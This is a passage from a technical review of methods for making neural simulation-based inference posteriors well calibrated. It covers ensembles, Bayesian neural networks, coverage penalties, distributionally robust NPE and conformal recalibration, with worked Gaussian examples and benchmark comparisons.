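The members' disagreement can also be used to check the posterior for a single observation, because measuring it doesn't require the true parameter. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, compute the KL divergence between every pair of members for the observation of interest. A large divergence means that at least one of the two posteriors is inaccurate, since they can't both be close to the exact one. But all the members may have converged to the same wrong answer, so a small divergence doesn't prove that they are accurate.

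For two normal posteriors with the same width, the divergence is half the square of the distance between their means in standard deviations, so a value of 0.07 corresponds to a shift of 0.37 standard deviations. In the Gaussian example with independent errors, the average divergence between two members is 1, which is a clear warning. As a rule of thumb, Alvey and colleagues want the largest divergence, divided by the number of parameters, to be much less than 1.

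Ensembles were trained on a two-parameter benchmark problem with increasing numbers of simulations. The divergence between ensemble members at first fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training simulations, and then reached a floor. More simulations no longer helped at that point because the remaining disagreement came from random starting weights and imperfect training. A researcher can use this pattern to decide whether to run more simulations or improve the training, but a low floor does not rule out errors that the members share.

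### Treating the weights as uncertain

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution p(w) over the network's weights w. Training updates it to a posterior over weights given the simulated pairs D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × q(θ₁ | x₁, w) × ... × q(θ_N | x_N, w)

Weights that assign high density to the true parameters become more probable. For a new observation, the estimator averages over all the weights that remain plausible:

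q̄(θ | x) = ∫ q(θ | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, the researcher draws several weight settings from p(w | D) and averages their posteriors. The result is again an ensemble, and its variance follows the same formula. With few simulations, many different weight settings fit the data, so the average should be wide.

*Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier work using Bayesian neural networks for simulation-based inference paid too little attention to the prior over weights, which matters most when simulations are few. Several groups had done such work, including Lemos, Cranmer and colleagues in *Robust Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, a study aimed at cosmology.

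The usual prior over network weights is an independent normal distribution with mean zero for each weight. This choice doesn't ensure that the network's posteriors are sensible before training. Suppose a network for the Gaussian problem outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when all its weights are zero. If the prior keeps the weights close to zero, the untrained network's 95% interval is about ±0.98, which contains a parameter drawn from N(0,1) only 67% of the time. This coverage depends on the width of the prior and on the network's architecture. On SLCP, none of the normal priors that Delaunoy and colleagues tried gave correct coverage before training. A handful of simulations can't be expected to correct an estimator that starts out miscalibrated.

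### A prior built on functions

Delaunoy and colleagues instead start from the posterior they want an untrained network to output. With no simulations, the sensible choice is the prior over the simulator's parameters, p(θ), which has exactly correct expected coverage. But if every network in the distribution returned p(θ), no amount of data could change the result. The networks' outputs therefore have to average to p(θ), while some of them differ from it.

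They describe this distribution with a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. Here, each function takes a pair (θ, x) and returns a posterior density. The process has two parts:

- The mean function is p(θ), whatever the value of x.
- The kernel sets how far a function may depart from p(θ) and how closely its values at different pairs are related. In the experiments, two values were strongly correlated only if both their parameters and their observations were close. The standard deviation was half the prior density.

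Averaging the functions gives the mean function, so before training the averaged posterior is p(θ) and its expected coverage is correct at every level. This holds for any kernel, so the kernel can encode known features of the posterior's shape, such as periodicity.

A network has weights, not a Gaussian process, so the next step is to find a prior over weights that produces similar functions. Delaunoy and colleagues give each weight its own normal distribution and tune all the means and standard deviations as follows:

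1. Draw a set of (θ, x) pairs spread uniformly over the possible ranges of parameters and data.
2. Sample weights from the current prior and compute the densities that the resulting networks give at those pairs.
3. Adjust the prior to reduce the KL divergence between the distribution of these densities and the Gaussian process.
4. Repeat with a new set of pairs.

This tuning needs no simulations if the range of the data is known in advance. On SLCP, the tuned prior gave almost perfect coverage before training.

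### Training and temperature

The exact posterior over weights is out of reach for a network of realistic size. Delaunoy and colleagues approximate it by mean-field variational inference, which again gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Training maximizes

E[sum of log q(θᵢ | xᵢ, w)] − T × KL(weight distribution, prior over weights)

where E averages over weights drawn from the distribution being fitted. The first term rewards a good fit to the simulations, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. The temperature T is 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference. Lower values weaken the prior, which can make the posterior more informative. To produce a posterior for a new observation, they sample 100 networks and average the results.

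Dividing the whole expression by a low temperature, such as T = 0.01, has the same effect as counting each simulation 100 times. The weight distribution then reflects much more data than the researcher has, which undermines the reason for using a Bayesian network.

### Results with tens to hundreds of simulations

Delaunoy and colleagues tested the method on SLCP, Two Moons, Lotka–Volterra and Spatial SIR. They compared it with plain and balanced versions of NPE and NRE and with ensembles of five, and took the median of three runs. They summarized coverage as expected coverage minus nominal level, averaged over all levels. This average is zero for a calibrated estimator, positive for a conservative one and −0.11 for the Gaussian estimator that reports 0.5. It can also be zero when errors at different levels cancel, so the full coverage curves are still needed.

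At a temperature of 1, the Bayesian networks were conservative or close to it with as few as about 10 simulations. The 2024 paper describes their coverage as conservative throughout, but Delaunoy reports in his later thesis that the coverage score was sometimes slightly negative. He still considers the method a large improvement on the others in the comparison.

The estimator was designed to start at the prior, which makes its good coverage with 10 simulations less impressive. Delaunoy and colleagues found that at the smallest budgets most of the sampled networks were slight variations on the prior, so their posteriors were safe but not very informative. Delaunoy writes that at a temperature of 1 the method may need orders of magnitude more simulations than plain NPE to reach the same log density at the true parameter.

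Lowering the temperature to 0.01 recovered much of this information but sometimes made the estimator overconfident. For one SLCP observation and a small budget, plain NPE excluded most of the relevant region. The low-temperature network excluded less of it, and the network at temperature 1 gave a wide region. Delaunoy and colleagues advise raising the temperature if the estimator is overconfident and lowering it if the posteriors are uninformative.

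Following this advice requires simulations for testing, which are scarce in the cases the method is meant for. Someone with 10 simulations can't measure coverage, so the safer choice is to leave the temperature at 1 and accept a posterior close to the prior.

### A test on expensive cosmological simulations

Delaunoy and colleagues also used Quijote, a collection of 44,100 simulations of how matter clumps together under gravity. The simulations took more than 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. They inferred two parameters, the density of matter in the universe and the strength of its clumping, from 24 numbers that describe how galaxies cluster at different distances. They had 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing.

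A single NPE network was overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative and gave a higher log density at the true parameters. A few hundred simulations were enough for calibrated and informative posteriors. These results are the best evidence that the method is useful in practice, because coverage improved without a loss of information.

Delaunoy and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 for this test, after finding that the network needed a value below 1 to predict the parameters reasonably well. With 200 test simulations, measured coverage at the 95% level has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The comparison was with a single network, so it does not show whether an ordinary ensemble would have done as well.

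Training takes about as much computing as it does for an ordinary network, but the researcher has to tune the prior first and run 100 networks for each posterior. All the experiments in the study took about 25,000 GPU hours. The extra computing is easy to justify for a simulator like Quijote, because a single simulation can take more computing than many network evaluations. It is harder to justify when simulations need little computing, because the researcher can run more of them instead.

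### How good is the distribution over weights?

The coverage theorem applies only to the Gaussian process before training. The tuned prior over weights approximates that process, and no theorem covers the estimator after training. Delaunoy states in his thesis that the method does not guarantee conservative posteriors.

The approximation to p(w | D) is another weakness. Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent, although many combinations of weights can produce the same output. Jiménez and colleagues note that variational methods often capture only one of the many separate regions of good weights. Deep ensembles may reach several regions because each member starts training from different weights. Delaunoy calls mean-field inference a rather simple choice and expects better algorithms and more tuning to help. Until someone compares several inference methods under the same prior,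 it remains unclear how much of the good coverage comes from accounting for uncertain weights and how much from staying close to p(θ).

Some newer work uses an approximation that takes less computation. *Amortized Probabilistic Retrieval of Atmospheric CO2 from OCO-2 Spectra Using Deep Learning* (2026) estimates carbon dioxide from satellite measurements. One of its two methods trains an ordinary network and then applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer. This places a normal distribution around that layer's trained weights, with a spread that depends on how sharply the loss rises as those weights change. The method adds the resulting variance to the variance of the errors on held-out data. Those errors already include some of the effect of imperfect weights, so the sum may count that effect twice, which would make the stated uncertainty wider.

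A last-layer approximation needs no retraining, but it ignores uncertainty in the weights of the earlier layers. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the assumption that the plausible weights follow a single normal distribution. Ignoring this uncertainty could be a serious problem for NPE, since the earlier layers determine which features of the data the estimated posterior can depend on.

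### Other ways to manage with few simulations

Other recent methods try to learn more from few simulations instead of widening the posterior to account for how few there are. *Multifidelity Simulation-Based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* first trains a network on many runs of a faster, less accurate simulator, then transfers what the network has learned to the slower one. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* reports that its pretrained network sometimes needs orders of magnitude fewer simulations than standard methods.

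A researcher can also train a fast substitute for the simulator, but the substitute's errors then enter the posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Surrogate-Based Amortized Bayesian Inference for Computationally Expensive Models* (Scheurer et al., 2026) estimates the uncertainty in the substitute and carries it through to the inferred parameters. This applies the principle behind a Bayesian neural network earlier, to the model that generates the training data.

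## Training against miscoverage and against worst-case data

Balancing and averaging tend to raise coverage without including it in the training loss. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, add a penalty for miscoverage to the loss, which works for both NPE and NRE. Laplante and colleagues instead assume that the training pairs misrepresent the simulator to some extent, and train the network to do well under the worst misrepresentation within a set distance.

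### Turning hits and misses into a loss

Training adjusts the network's weights by following the gradient of the loss. A count of hits has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't affect which cases are hits.

Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no outcome with the rank of the true parameter's density, as in simulation-based calibration. For a pair (θ, x), let a be the share of the estimated posterior's probability at parameter values with lower density than the true θ. The pair is a hit at the 95% level if a is at least 0.05. In the Gaussian example with x = 1 and θ = 1.6, the estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a = 0.028, a miss, while the exact posterior gives a = 0.12, a hit. Values of a should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but an overconfident estimator produces too many small ones.

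Each training step works as follows:

1. For each pair in a batch of 128, draw 16 parameter values from the prior and weight each by q(θ | x)/p(θ), so that together they represent the estimated posterior.
2. Estimate a as the share of the weight on draws whose density is lower than that of the true parameter.
3. Sort the estimates from smallest to largest. If they are evenly spread, the i-th of N is close to i/N.
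4. Square the amount by which each sorted estimate falls short of i/N, average these squares, multiply by a strength λ and add the result to the usual loss.

For NPE, the full loss on a batch is

−(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ) + λ (1/N) Σ max(i/N − a₍ᵢ₎, 0)²

where a₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest estimate. For NRE, the cross-entropy takes the place of the first term. The default λ is 5.

Sorting and comparing densities still have no useful gradient. For the comparison, the program computes the exact yes or no but substitutes a gradually rising function when computing the gradient. For sorting, it uses a published differentiable approximation.

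The draws come from the prior because an NRE network gives densities but no samples. When the posterior is narrow, the draws may all miss its high-density region. If the 95% region fills 1% of a uniform prior's range, there is only a 15% chance that at least one of the 16 draws lands inside it. When none does, every draw has a lower density than a true parameter inside the region, so the estimate of a is 1 and the estimator looks more conservative than it is.

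### Penalizing overconfidence only, or all miscoverage

A second version of the loss leaves out the maximum, so it also penalizes coverage above the nominal level. In the Gaussian example, with averages over all possible pairs, this version gives the same penalty of 0.014 to the estimator that reports 0.5 and the one that reports 1. The one-sided version penalizes only the first, also by 0.014. At the default strength, this penalty adds 0.07 to the overconfident estimator's loss, much less than the 0.47 that balancing adds at its default.

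The two-sided version worked less well. Falkiewicz and colleagues found that it often produced S-shaped coverage curves, with overconfident regions at low nominal levels and conservative ones at high levels. It also gave a lower log density at the true parameters than the one-sided version, which they present as their main method.

Neither version can identify the exact posterior without the usual NPE loss. In the Gaussian example, an estimator with mean x/4 and standard deviation 0.79 has exactly correct expected coverage at every level, because its extra width makes up for its misplaced mean. The prior also has correct expected coverage, as does a continuous range of estimators between it and the exact posterior. The NPE loss is lowest for the exact posterior, at 1.072, compared with 1.184 for this estimator and 1.419 for the prior.

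A more serious limitation is that the penalty uses the training pairs. When a network fits 50 coefficients to 100 pairs, its 95% intervals have about 95% coverage on those pairs but 74% on new ones. The penalty would be close to zero and do little to correct the low coverage there.

### Results of the coverage penalty

Falkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless found a clear improvement. They ran tests on six simulators from the benchmark by Hermans and colleagues, with eight simulation budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 and 10,000 test pairs, and averaged the coverage of five networks. With the one-sided penalty, NRE was conservative in every case except SLCP with 1,024 simulations. Its log density at the true parameters was usually higher than balanced NRE's and close to plain NRE's.

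The penalized version of NPE failed on the gravitational wave problem at every budget. Falkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that was too weak, both here and on SLCP, and expect a larger λ to fix it, but they report no run that confirms this. On the M/G/1 queueing problem, extreme observations made NPE hard to train at the four largest budgets, and its log density fell as the budget grew.

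On some problems, the penalty raised the log density above that of plain NPE, which they attribute to less overfitting. Noise in the estimates of a may also contribute. With only 16 draws, the estimates scatter toward 0 and 1, and the one-sided penalty counts only the scatter toward 0, so it favors wider posteriors even when coverage on the training pairs is correct. This is consistent with one of their results for NRE on the Weinberg problem with 1,024 simulations, where using more draws brought coverage down toward the nominal level and raised the log density.

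Training with the penalty took about twice as long on a graphics processor (GPU). On an ordinary processor, training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws.

### A coverage penalty that needs only samples

This penalty requires a density, so it cannot train diffusion models and other generators that provide only samples. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) builds a penalty from samples alone, using the same regions as TARP, the test that ranks distances from a reference point. For one rule that assigns a reference point to each observation, the penalty is the squared difference between coverage and nominal level, averaged over all levels. This result is then averaged over many rules.

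The choice of rules matters because errors at different observations can cancel. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally likely observations. Under one rule, the 50% regions have local coverage of 70% for the first observation and 30% for the second, which average to the correct 50%. Under another rule, the figures are 60% and 40%, which also average to 50%. A mixed rule that uses the first rule for the first observation and the second rule for the second gives 70% and 40%, and the average of 55% reveals the error.

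Training uses randomly drawn mixed rules. Each rule divides the possible observations into two groups with a flat boundary and shifts the reference points differently in each group. Averaged over all such rules and all pairs the simulator can produce, the penalty is provably zero only for the exact posterior, provided that both densities are continuous and positive everywhere. This result needs only the mixed rules, whereas TARP's theorem requires checking every possible rule. It is also stronger than any guarantee from the density-based penalty, which the prior also satisfies. It does not protect against overfitting to a finite training set.

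On simulation-based inference benchmarks, the new penalty matched a density-based one. It was also the only penalty tried that gave calibrated posteriors on all three image reconstruction problems, as judged by a separate calibration test.

### Training against the worst nearby distribution

The method of Laplante and colleagues targets overfitting directly. Ordinary NPE minimizes the average loss over n training pairs. Distributionally robust NPE, or robust NPE for short, minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions of pairs close to the training set:

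minimize over φ: max over P̃ within distance ε of the training set, E_P̃[−log q(θ | x)]

φ stands for the network's weights, and the distance is the Wasserstein distance, defined here as the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When the radius ε is 0, this is ordinary NPE. With a larger radius, a network that puts a sharp peak at each training parameter does badly, because moving the parameters slightly takes them off the peaks.

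Their theorem connects this loss to coverage in two steps:

- If ε is large enough for the number of simulations, the distribution that the simulator really produces lies within the radius with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the true NPE loss, for any network.
- The true NPE loss minus the loss of the exact posterior is never smaller than the KL-based miscoverage or miscalibration, so the worst-case loss minus the loss of the exact posterior bounds both.

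The theorem needs only a mild condition on the tails of the distribution. It bounds the size of coverage errors but not their direction, so it doesn't guarantee conservative regions. The bound can also be loose. Suppose the training set in the Gaussian example represents the simulator perfectly and the radius is 0.1. Among normal posteriors centered on x/2, the lowest worst-case loss is 1.219, reached at a standard deviation of 0.82. Subtracting the exact posterior's loss of 1.072 gives a bound of 0.147 on the KL-based miscoverage. The estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 has a miscoverage of 0.090, so the bound would not rule out an error that large. In a real problem, the researcher doesn't know the exact posterior's loss and so cannot calculate the bound.

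### The version that researchers can compute

Finding the worst distribution exactly would require a separate search around every training pair at every step. Laplante and colleagues replace the search with an approximation for small moves. If a pair moves slightly, its loss changes by the size of the move times the slope of the loss in that direction. When the root-mean-square move is ε, the average loss can rise by at most about ε times the root-mean-square slope. The training loss becomes

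(1/n) Σ −log q(θᵢ | xᵢ) + ε √[(1/n) Σ ‖∇ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ)‖²]

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the parameter and the data, not the network's weights. The second term penalizes posteriors whose log density changes quickly around the training pairs.

For the Gaussian estimators with mean x/2, reported standard deviations of 0.5, 0.707 and 1 give root-mean-square slopes of 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8, so the penalties at a radius of 0.1 are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. At this radius, the total loss is lowest at a standard deviation of 0.81, where the 95% interval has 97.5% coverage. Unlike balancing and the coverage penalty, this term changes the best solution even with unlimited simulations, so the radius has to shrink as the simulation budget grows.

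### Where the guarantee stops

The computable loss leaves out a remainder proportional to ε². Laplante and colleagues expect this remainder to be negligible. They prove that it vanishes as the radius shrinks, but only for a network fixed in advance, not for one fitted to the data. Without the remainder, the computable loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true loss.

In the Gaussian example, leaving out the remainder barely changes the best standard deviation, which is 0.81 without it and 0.82 with the exact worst-case loss. The remainder matters a great deal for a network that memorizes its training pairs. If each posterior peaks exactly at the training parameter, the slope there is zero, however narrow the peak. If these posteriors are normal and share one standard deviation, the computable loss can fall without limit as that standard deviation shrinks, whereas minimizing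 the exact worst-case loss would keep it at or above ε.

The radius is the larger problem. For Two Moons, the artificial problem with two crescents, Laplante and colleagues calculated a radius that satisfies the theorem with 95% probability. It is 8.90 with 1,024 simulations and 5.11 with 16,384. At least 95% of the pairs lie in a box in which no two points are more than 4.5 apart, so either radius allows almost any distribution. The radius in the theorem shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of simulations and d is the number of parameters and data values combined, so adding simulations helps less in higher dimensions. For SLCP, d is 13, so halving the radius takes about 8,000 times as many simulations.

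For Two Moons, estimating the needed distance by resampling the simulations gives a radius of about 0.13, which satisfies the theorem up to estimation error. But the researchers chose the radius in their experiments by validation, which gave values of about 0.001, so the theorem does not cover the networks they tested. The case for robust NPE, like the case for the other remedies, rests on experimental results.

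To choose the radius, they hold out 10% of the simulations for validation, train networks at ten radii between 0.001 and 10, and pick the radius with the lowest estimated KL-based miscalibration. They then retrain on all the simulations. With a budget of 1,024 simulations, the validation set has only about 100 pairs, so they estimate the miscalibration with a very simple classifier whose inputs are each pair's rank and the total variance of its posterior. The classifier adds the effects of these two inputs, so it cannot represent a rank error that depends on the variance. It therefore misses errors that cancel between observations and would give the prior a perfect score, even though the exact KL-based measure was designed to avoid this.

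Held-out NPE loss is a simpler criterion without that flaw. On SLCP and Lotka–Volterra, it led to slightly more conservative posteriors than the miscalibration estimate did, which is a reason to prefer it if overconfidence is the main concern.

### Four training losses compared

Laplante and colleagues compared plain NPE, balanced NPE, the coverage penalty and robust NPE on four simulators (SLCP, Lotka–Volterra, Two Moons and Inverse Kinematics) at five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations. In Inverse Kinematics, the task is to infer a robot arm's base height and joint angles from the position of its tip. They trained five networks per setting from different random seeds and measured coverage on 500 test pairs.

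They also used the CAMELS cosmological simulations, which include gas and galaxy formation. They inferred the density of matter and how strongly it clumps from 39 summary statistics, using 900 simulations for training and 100 for testing.

| Problem | Plain NPE | Balanced NPE | Coverage penalty | Robust NPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCP | Overconfident | Conservative overall | Not conservative | Conservative |
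| Lotka–Volterra | Overconfident | Overconfident at small budgets | Conservative | Slightly overconfident at 1,024 |
| Two Moons | Near nominal on average | Conservative, too wide at large budgets | Conservative | Near nominal |
| Inverse Kinematics | Near nominal on average | Overconfident at small budgets, too wide at large ones | Conservative, some results missing | Near nominal |
| CAMELS | Severely overconfident | Strongly overconfident | Overconfident at every level | Closest to nominal |

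Robust NPE also had the lowest held-out loss overall, often lower than plain NPE's. On Two Moons and Inverse Kinematics, its coverage varied less between runs than plain NPE's. The coverage penalty was numerically unstable in long training runs, and some settings, such as Inverse Kinematics with 16,384 simulations, have no result.

CAMELS is the most realistic of the five problems and shows the largest differences. Robust NPE had the best coverage and the lowest loss there, followed by the coverage penalty, balanced NPE and plain NPE. With 100 test simulations, the standard error of measured coverage is 2.2 percentage points at the 95% level and 4.7 points at the 68% level. All five runs used the same test set, so averaging them does not reduce this error much.

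The comparison favors robust NPE in one respect, because Laplante and colleagues tuned its radius for each problem but left the other two penalties at their default strengths. They checked whether this mattered by tuning those penalties in two settings with 1,024 simulations. Tuning the coverage penalty did not change its coverage. Tuning the balancing strength, which raised it from 100 to about 415 on average, lowered the held-out loss considerably, but coverage remained too low. They did not repeat this check on CAMELS.

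The paper is also inconsistent about which problems the two older penalties failed on. Its main text gives the failures shown in the table, but its appendix says the coverage penalty had trouble with Lotka–Volterra and balancing had trouble with SLCP. The appendix also prints the one-sided coverage penalty with the sign reversed, which would penalize conservative posteriors. The results suggest this is only a printing error, but anyone implementing the penalty should use the formula from Falkiewicz and colleagues.

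Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues found balanced NPE overconfident on Two Moons, while Laplante and colleagues found it conservative. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, which may matter as much as the balancing penalty.

### Early stopping and smaller networks

The networks in the main comparison trained for 1,000 passes through the data, or until training became unstable in the case of the coverage penalty. None used early stopping, so plain NPE had little protection from overfitting.

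Laplante and colleagues tested early stopping on Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations. It made all four methods more conservative overall and lowered the held-out loss for all but the coverage penalty. Plain NPE improved most, while robust NPE was fairly well calibrated with or without early stopping. Shrinking the network from 6 layers to 3 and from 128 to 32 units per hidden layer also tended to improve coverage and loss. Plain NPE got worse as the network grew, but robust NPE and the coverage penalty were less sensitive to network size.

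Robust NPE's advantage in the main comparison would therefore probably shrink against a carefully trained plain network. It is unclear by how much, because these checks cover only one simulator at one budget. The same test on CAMELS would be more informative.

Robust NPE's failure on Lotka–Volterra seems easy to correct. When Laplante and colleagues changed the selection rule to favor larger radii, the posterior became more conservative and the held-out loss fell slightly.

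### Choosing a remedy for a given budget

Whether robust NPE is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to choose the radius. On Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, plain NPE trained in 73 seconds and robust NPE with a fixed radius in 93 seconds, but the whole procedure with ten trial radii took 1,521 seconds. With 16,384 simulations, the times were 826, 976 and 13,138 seconds. At the smaller budget, the whole procedure took 1,448 seconds longer than plain NPE. That is enough time to run about 76,000 more simulations at the speed Hermans and colleagues reported for their Lotka–Volterra simulator, but only 37 with their stellar stream simulator. For a fast simulator, running more simulations is the better use of the time.

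Among the training penalties, robust NPE has the strongest evidence for use with a slow simulator and roughly 1,000 to 2,000 simulations, mainly because of CAMELS. Early stopping and a smaller network are still worth trying first, since both take little effort and can be combined with robust NPE. The comparison did not include ensembles or Bayesian neural networks, so it is not known whether robust NPE would beat them with the same number of simulations.

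Choosing a radius by validation is hardly possible with only tens or a few hundred simulations, since a budget of 100 leaves ten validation pairs. Of these remedies, only Bayesian neural networks have published results at that scale, and their posteriors may stay close to the prior.

With budgets of several thousand simulations or more, the best radius is usually smaller, so robust NPE becomes more like plain NPE. Some protection is still useful, because plain NPE without early stopping remained overconfident on SLCP and Lotka–Volterra as the budget grew. Balancing is less attractive at these budgets because it made posteriors unnecessarily wide on two of the four simulators.

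NRE can be trained with either balancing or the coverage penalty. Balancing adds almost no computation and produced conservative posteriors at every budget in its original test. The coverage penalty about doubles the training time on a GPU but usually gives more informative posteriors. Of these methods, only the penalty of Remy and colleagues applies to a diffusion model that provides only samples.

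All of these methods try to improve the posterior itself. Delaunoy points out that a researcher who needs only credible regions can adjust them after training, without changing the network.

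## Recalibrating credible regions after training

The simplest way to adjust a credible region after training is to use a higher nominal level. In the Gaussian example, the estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 has 83% coverage at its 95% level. An interval with 95% coverage must extend 1.39 to either side of the mean, which is 2.77 of the estimator's standard deviations. The estimator assigns 99.4% of its probability to that interval, so a researcher who wants 95% coverage can report the estimator's 99.4% region.

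In a real problem, the researcher can find the right level from fresh simulated pairs. For each pair, they compute the lowest nominal level at which the region contains the true parameter. For the pair with x = 1 and θ = 1.6, for instance, this level is 97.2%. The researcher then uses the level that is high enough for 95% of the pairs. A limited number of pairs gives only an estimate of this level, but a small correction makes the coverage guarantee exact.

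### Split conformal prediction

The corrected procedure is split conformal prediction, which statisticians developed for predicting an unknown quantity from known features. Here the unknown quantity is the parameter and the features are the observation. With 999 calibration pairs and a target of 95%, it works as follows:

1. Draw 999 pairs (θ, x) from the prior and simulator, and keep them out of training. These are the calibration set.
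2. Give each pair a score that is higher when θ fits the estimated posterior for x less well. The score can be the level described above or the inverse density, 1/q(θ | x).
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold t.
4. For a new observation x, report all parameter values whose score is at most t.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that reordering the pairs does not change their joint distribution. If a new pair comes from the same prior and simulator, its score and the 999 calibration scores are exchangeable, so if there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at or below the 950th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is at most 950, which has probability 950/1,000, or 95%.

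For n calibration pairs and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Expected coverage is then at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A 95% region needs at least 19 pairs, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores and the region has to include every parameter value.

The proof requires no assumptions about the estimator's quality, so it applies even to the overfitted network with 50 coefficients, whose nominal 95% intervals have 74% coverage. For this network, the nominal 99.93% region has 95% coverage.

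The 95% is an average over both calibration sets and new pairs. Each calibration set produces regions with a fixed coverage, which varies from set to set. With 999 pairs, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 950 and 50. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for 99 pairs. Nearly half of all calibration sets of 999 pairs give coverage slightly below 95%. Using the 959th smallest score instead raises coverage to at least 95% for more than nine in ten of these sets.

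Testing coverage after recalibration requires another set of fresh pairs, because the recalibrated regions contain the true parameters for about 95% of the calibration pairs by construction.

### Choosing the estimator with the smallest regions

A region that contains every possible parameter value has perfect coverage but is useless. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses conformal prediction to calibrate several estimators and chooses among them by the size of their regions. Its method, CANVI, uses the inverse density as the score, computes a threshold for each estimator, and picks the estimator whose regions have the smallest estimated average size.

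This choice breaks exchangeability because it favors estimators whose thresholds happen to be too low on the calibration set. CANVI restores the guarantee by computing a new threshold for the chosen estimator on a second calibration set. If the densities are smooth enough and the size estimates are accurate, the chosen regions are provably close in size to the smallest available, with high probability.

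The sizes of an overconfident estimator's regions are hard to estimate because the regions have to extend far into areas where the estimator puts almost no probability, so its own samples rarely land there. Patel and colleagues therefore mix in samples from the prior. For one overconfident estimator, the estimated size was 51 without the prior samples and 1.4 with them, compared with a true size of 1.3.

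They tested CANVI on networks trained with the NPE loss, the ELBO or the IWBO. The ELBO and IWBO are common in variational inference and tend to concentrate the posterior on part of the plausible range. The first test problem was a time series with two parameters, and the second was a galaxy spectrum with 11 parameters.

| Problem | Training objective | Coverage of 95% regions before | Coverage after | Estimated or computed region size |
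|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | ELBO | 4% | 95.0% | 1.3 |
| Time series | IWBO | 41% | 95.5% | 1.4 |
| Time series | NPE loss | 93% | 94.9% | 0.75 |
| Galaxy spectrum | ELBO | 68% | 95.0% | Infinite |
| Galaxy spectrum | IWBO | 92% | 95.1% | 1.4 billion |
| Galaxy spectrum | NPE loss | 95% | 94.6% | 5.4 million |

Recalibration corrected the coverage in every case, even where the original regions almost never contained the parameter. But for the ELBO network on galaxy spectra, the density threshold was zero to within the computer's precision, so the region excluded nothing. The IWBO network's regions were also too large to be informative.

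Region size is an incomplete measure of an estimator's quality. In the Gaussian example, the estimators with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.707 and 1 all get the same interval, x/2 ± 1.39, so CANVI cannot identify the exact posterior among them. It would reject the prior, whose interval extends 1.96 to either side. Held-out NPE loss distinguishes all four and is the better criterion for someone who also needs the density.

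Another drawback of using one density threshold for every observation is that even an exact posterior does not generally give the usual credible regions or correct local coverage, contrary to what Patel and colleagues write. For example, suppose the exact posterior is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of the observations and 1 for the rest. A single threshold with 95% expected coverage then gives local coverage of 97% for the narrow posteriors and 93% for the wide ones. Using the nominal level as the score avoids this problem, because the region with a given level has the same local coverage for every observation if the posterior is exact.

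### Adjusting regions to the observation

*CP4SBI* develops two ways to bring coverage closer to the nominal level for individual observations. One divides the possible observations into cells and calibrates each cell separately:

1. Compute the scores of the calibration pairs and split the pairs into two groups.
2. With one group, train a regression tree to predict the score from x. The tree divides the observations into cells within which the scores are similar.
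3. With the other group, compute a separate conformal threshold in each cell.
4. For a new observation, use the threshold of the cell that contains it.

Average coverage within each cell is then at least 95% for any number of calibration pairs. Local coverage approaches 95% as the calibration set grows, if each cell keeps enough pairs and the scores within it become similar enough.

The other approach transforms the score. For each pair, the researcher draws samples from the estimated posterior for x and calculates the share whose score is no higher than that of the true parameter. With density-based scores, this share is the lowest nominal level at which the credible region contains the parameter, so the method amounts to the level adjustment described at the beginning of this section, plus the conformal correction. It needs no simulations beyond the calibration set because the samples come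 from the trained network.

This approach has a weaker guarantee. Expected coverage is at least 95% for any calibration set size, but local coverage is correct only in the limit where the estimator becomes exact. For an inexact estimator with many calibration pairs and posterior samples, local coverage differs from the adjusted level by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the estimated and exact posteriors at x, averaged over the estimated posterior. For the Gaussian estimator that reports 0.5, this bound is 22 percentage points, while the actual error at its 95% level is 12 points.

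The approaches give different local coverage for the Gaussian estimator whose standard deviation is 0.61 when x is positive and 0.93 otherwise. Its expected coverage is already 95%, so adjusting the level changes nothing, and local coverage stays at 91% for positive x and 99% otherwise. A single density threshold gives 92% and 98%, and a tree that splits the observations at zero gives 95% on both sides.

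*CP4SBI* compares the methods on ten benchmark problems at the 90% level. Each run used 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. Across 50 runs with NPE, both approaches had significantly better local coverage than the alternatives on eight of the ten problems. A single threshold was best on Lotka–Volterra. With a diffusion model, whose density the researchers approximated from samples, the tree was among the best methods on seven problems.

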